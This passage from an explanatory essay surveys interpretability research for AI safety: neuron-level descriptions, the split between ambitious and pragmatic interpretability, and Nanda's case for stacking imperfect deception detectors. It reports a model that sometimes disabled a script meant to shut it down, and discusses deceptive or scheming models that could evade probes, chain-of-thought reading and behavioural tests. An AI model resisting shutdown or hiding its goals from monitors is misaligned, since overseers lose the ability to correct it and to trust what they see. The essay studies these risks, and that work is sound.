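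Arora, Wu and colleagues had already provided independent support for part of this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly with neurons. Two of the four researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, founded the research organisation Transluce.

Other researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty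 of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. A person can know every word in a novel and still not follow the plot. In the same way, knowing what makes each neuron fire is a start, but an overseer needs to know what millions of neurons do together. A neuron's label, like a feature's, also doesn't show the model's attitude toward what the label describes.

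If Cammarata is right, the practical benefit is still large, because researchers could study the network itself, with no dictionary in between and no reconstruction error. But the 2% to 4% of poles not yet understood is a large number. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, which leaves between 65,000 and 130,000 to explain. The descriptions are also best for strong activations, and the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text. A goal that worked through weak activations of many neurons, on rare inputs, would barely affect either result.

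### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is worth pursuing. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped pursuing this goal, partly because of the reconstruction error. Another reason was *self-repair*, the tendency of other parts to take over from a disabled one, which makes experiments misleading. Models had also become agents that use tools over many steps, with a random choice at every token, so the algorithm to be explained was far more complicated.

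The team now begins with a problem that matters for safety and picks a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in that researchers can work on today, such as finding a planted goal. They try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they made the instructions clearer, the model always complied. The team concedes that ambitious research with no immediate aim may lead to the biggest discoveries, but they want to judge it by what it achieves on tasks and give no credit for a lower reconstruction error.

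Gao replied within days, arguing mainly by analogy with debugging software. A programmer who adds print statements sees one value at a time and may form a confused or wrong picture of the program. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks that a real understanding of mechanisms would help most when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. It should also carry over better to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

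One commenter on Gao's post raised an objection that bears directly on ruling a goal out. Nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, so suppose we ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. To be certain of the answer, this person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network makes it false, which again requires accounting for the whole network. The commenter concluded that complete understanding is unattainable, and that anything less is hard to distinguish from pragmatic understanding.

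This seems right about certainty, but a developer can use evidence that falls short of it. A method that covered 99.9% of a model's mechanisms and listed the rest would support a much stronger claim than a few probes. Nobody has such a method for a large model, so for now the disagreement is about which research to fund.

Another commenter defended ambitious work on different grounds. Pragmatic tools provide a warning signal, and developers will be tempted to train a model until the signal goes away, which may teach the model to hide what the signal detects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, made the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A deeper understanding wouldn't remove the temptation, but it might let developers find the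 source of the problem and fix that instead.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since become more pragmatic too. For years it mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

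The reasons are mostly about demand for other work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers need ways to monitor activations directly. After incidents like the attack on a real software project, someone also has to work out what the model was thinking. None of this means full decomposition is impossible. But with both teams concentrating elsewhere, fewer people are working on evidence that could support a claim that a model has *no* harmful goal.

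### Nanda on finding deception

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that interpretability isn't reliable enough to replace tests of behaviour, though he agrees that those tests are unreliable against a capable deceiver. Existing interpretability tools have errors of unknown importance, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether there was none or whether they missed it. He was rejecting a common argument that interpretability is the one reliable way to catch a deceptive model, since a capable deceiver could behave well in every test but couldn't hide its activations. In an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he added that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

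Nanda instead proposes using several imperfect methods together. Suppose a probe misses 20% of deceptive models, reading the chain of thought misses 30%, and behavioural tests miss 50%. If the failures are independent, only $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 3\%$ of deceptive models get past all three. But if every model that gets past the probe also gets past the other two, 20% still go undetected, the same as with the probe alone.

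How much the methods' failures overlap therefore matters. Methods that read activations should fail for different reasons from methods that read text, so it is useful to have both. But they can share a weakness. For example, a probe trained on cases of deception that researchers first noticed in a model's writing may work only on models whose writing shows signs of deception. Developers could estimate the overlap by running every method on the same set of planted goals and counting the goals that every method misses.
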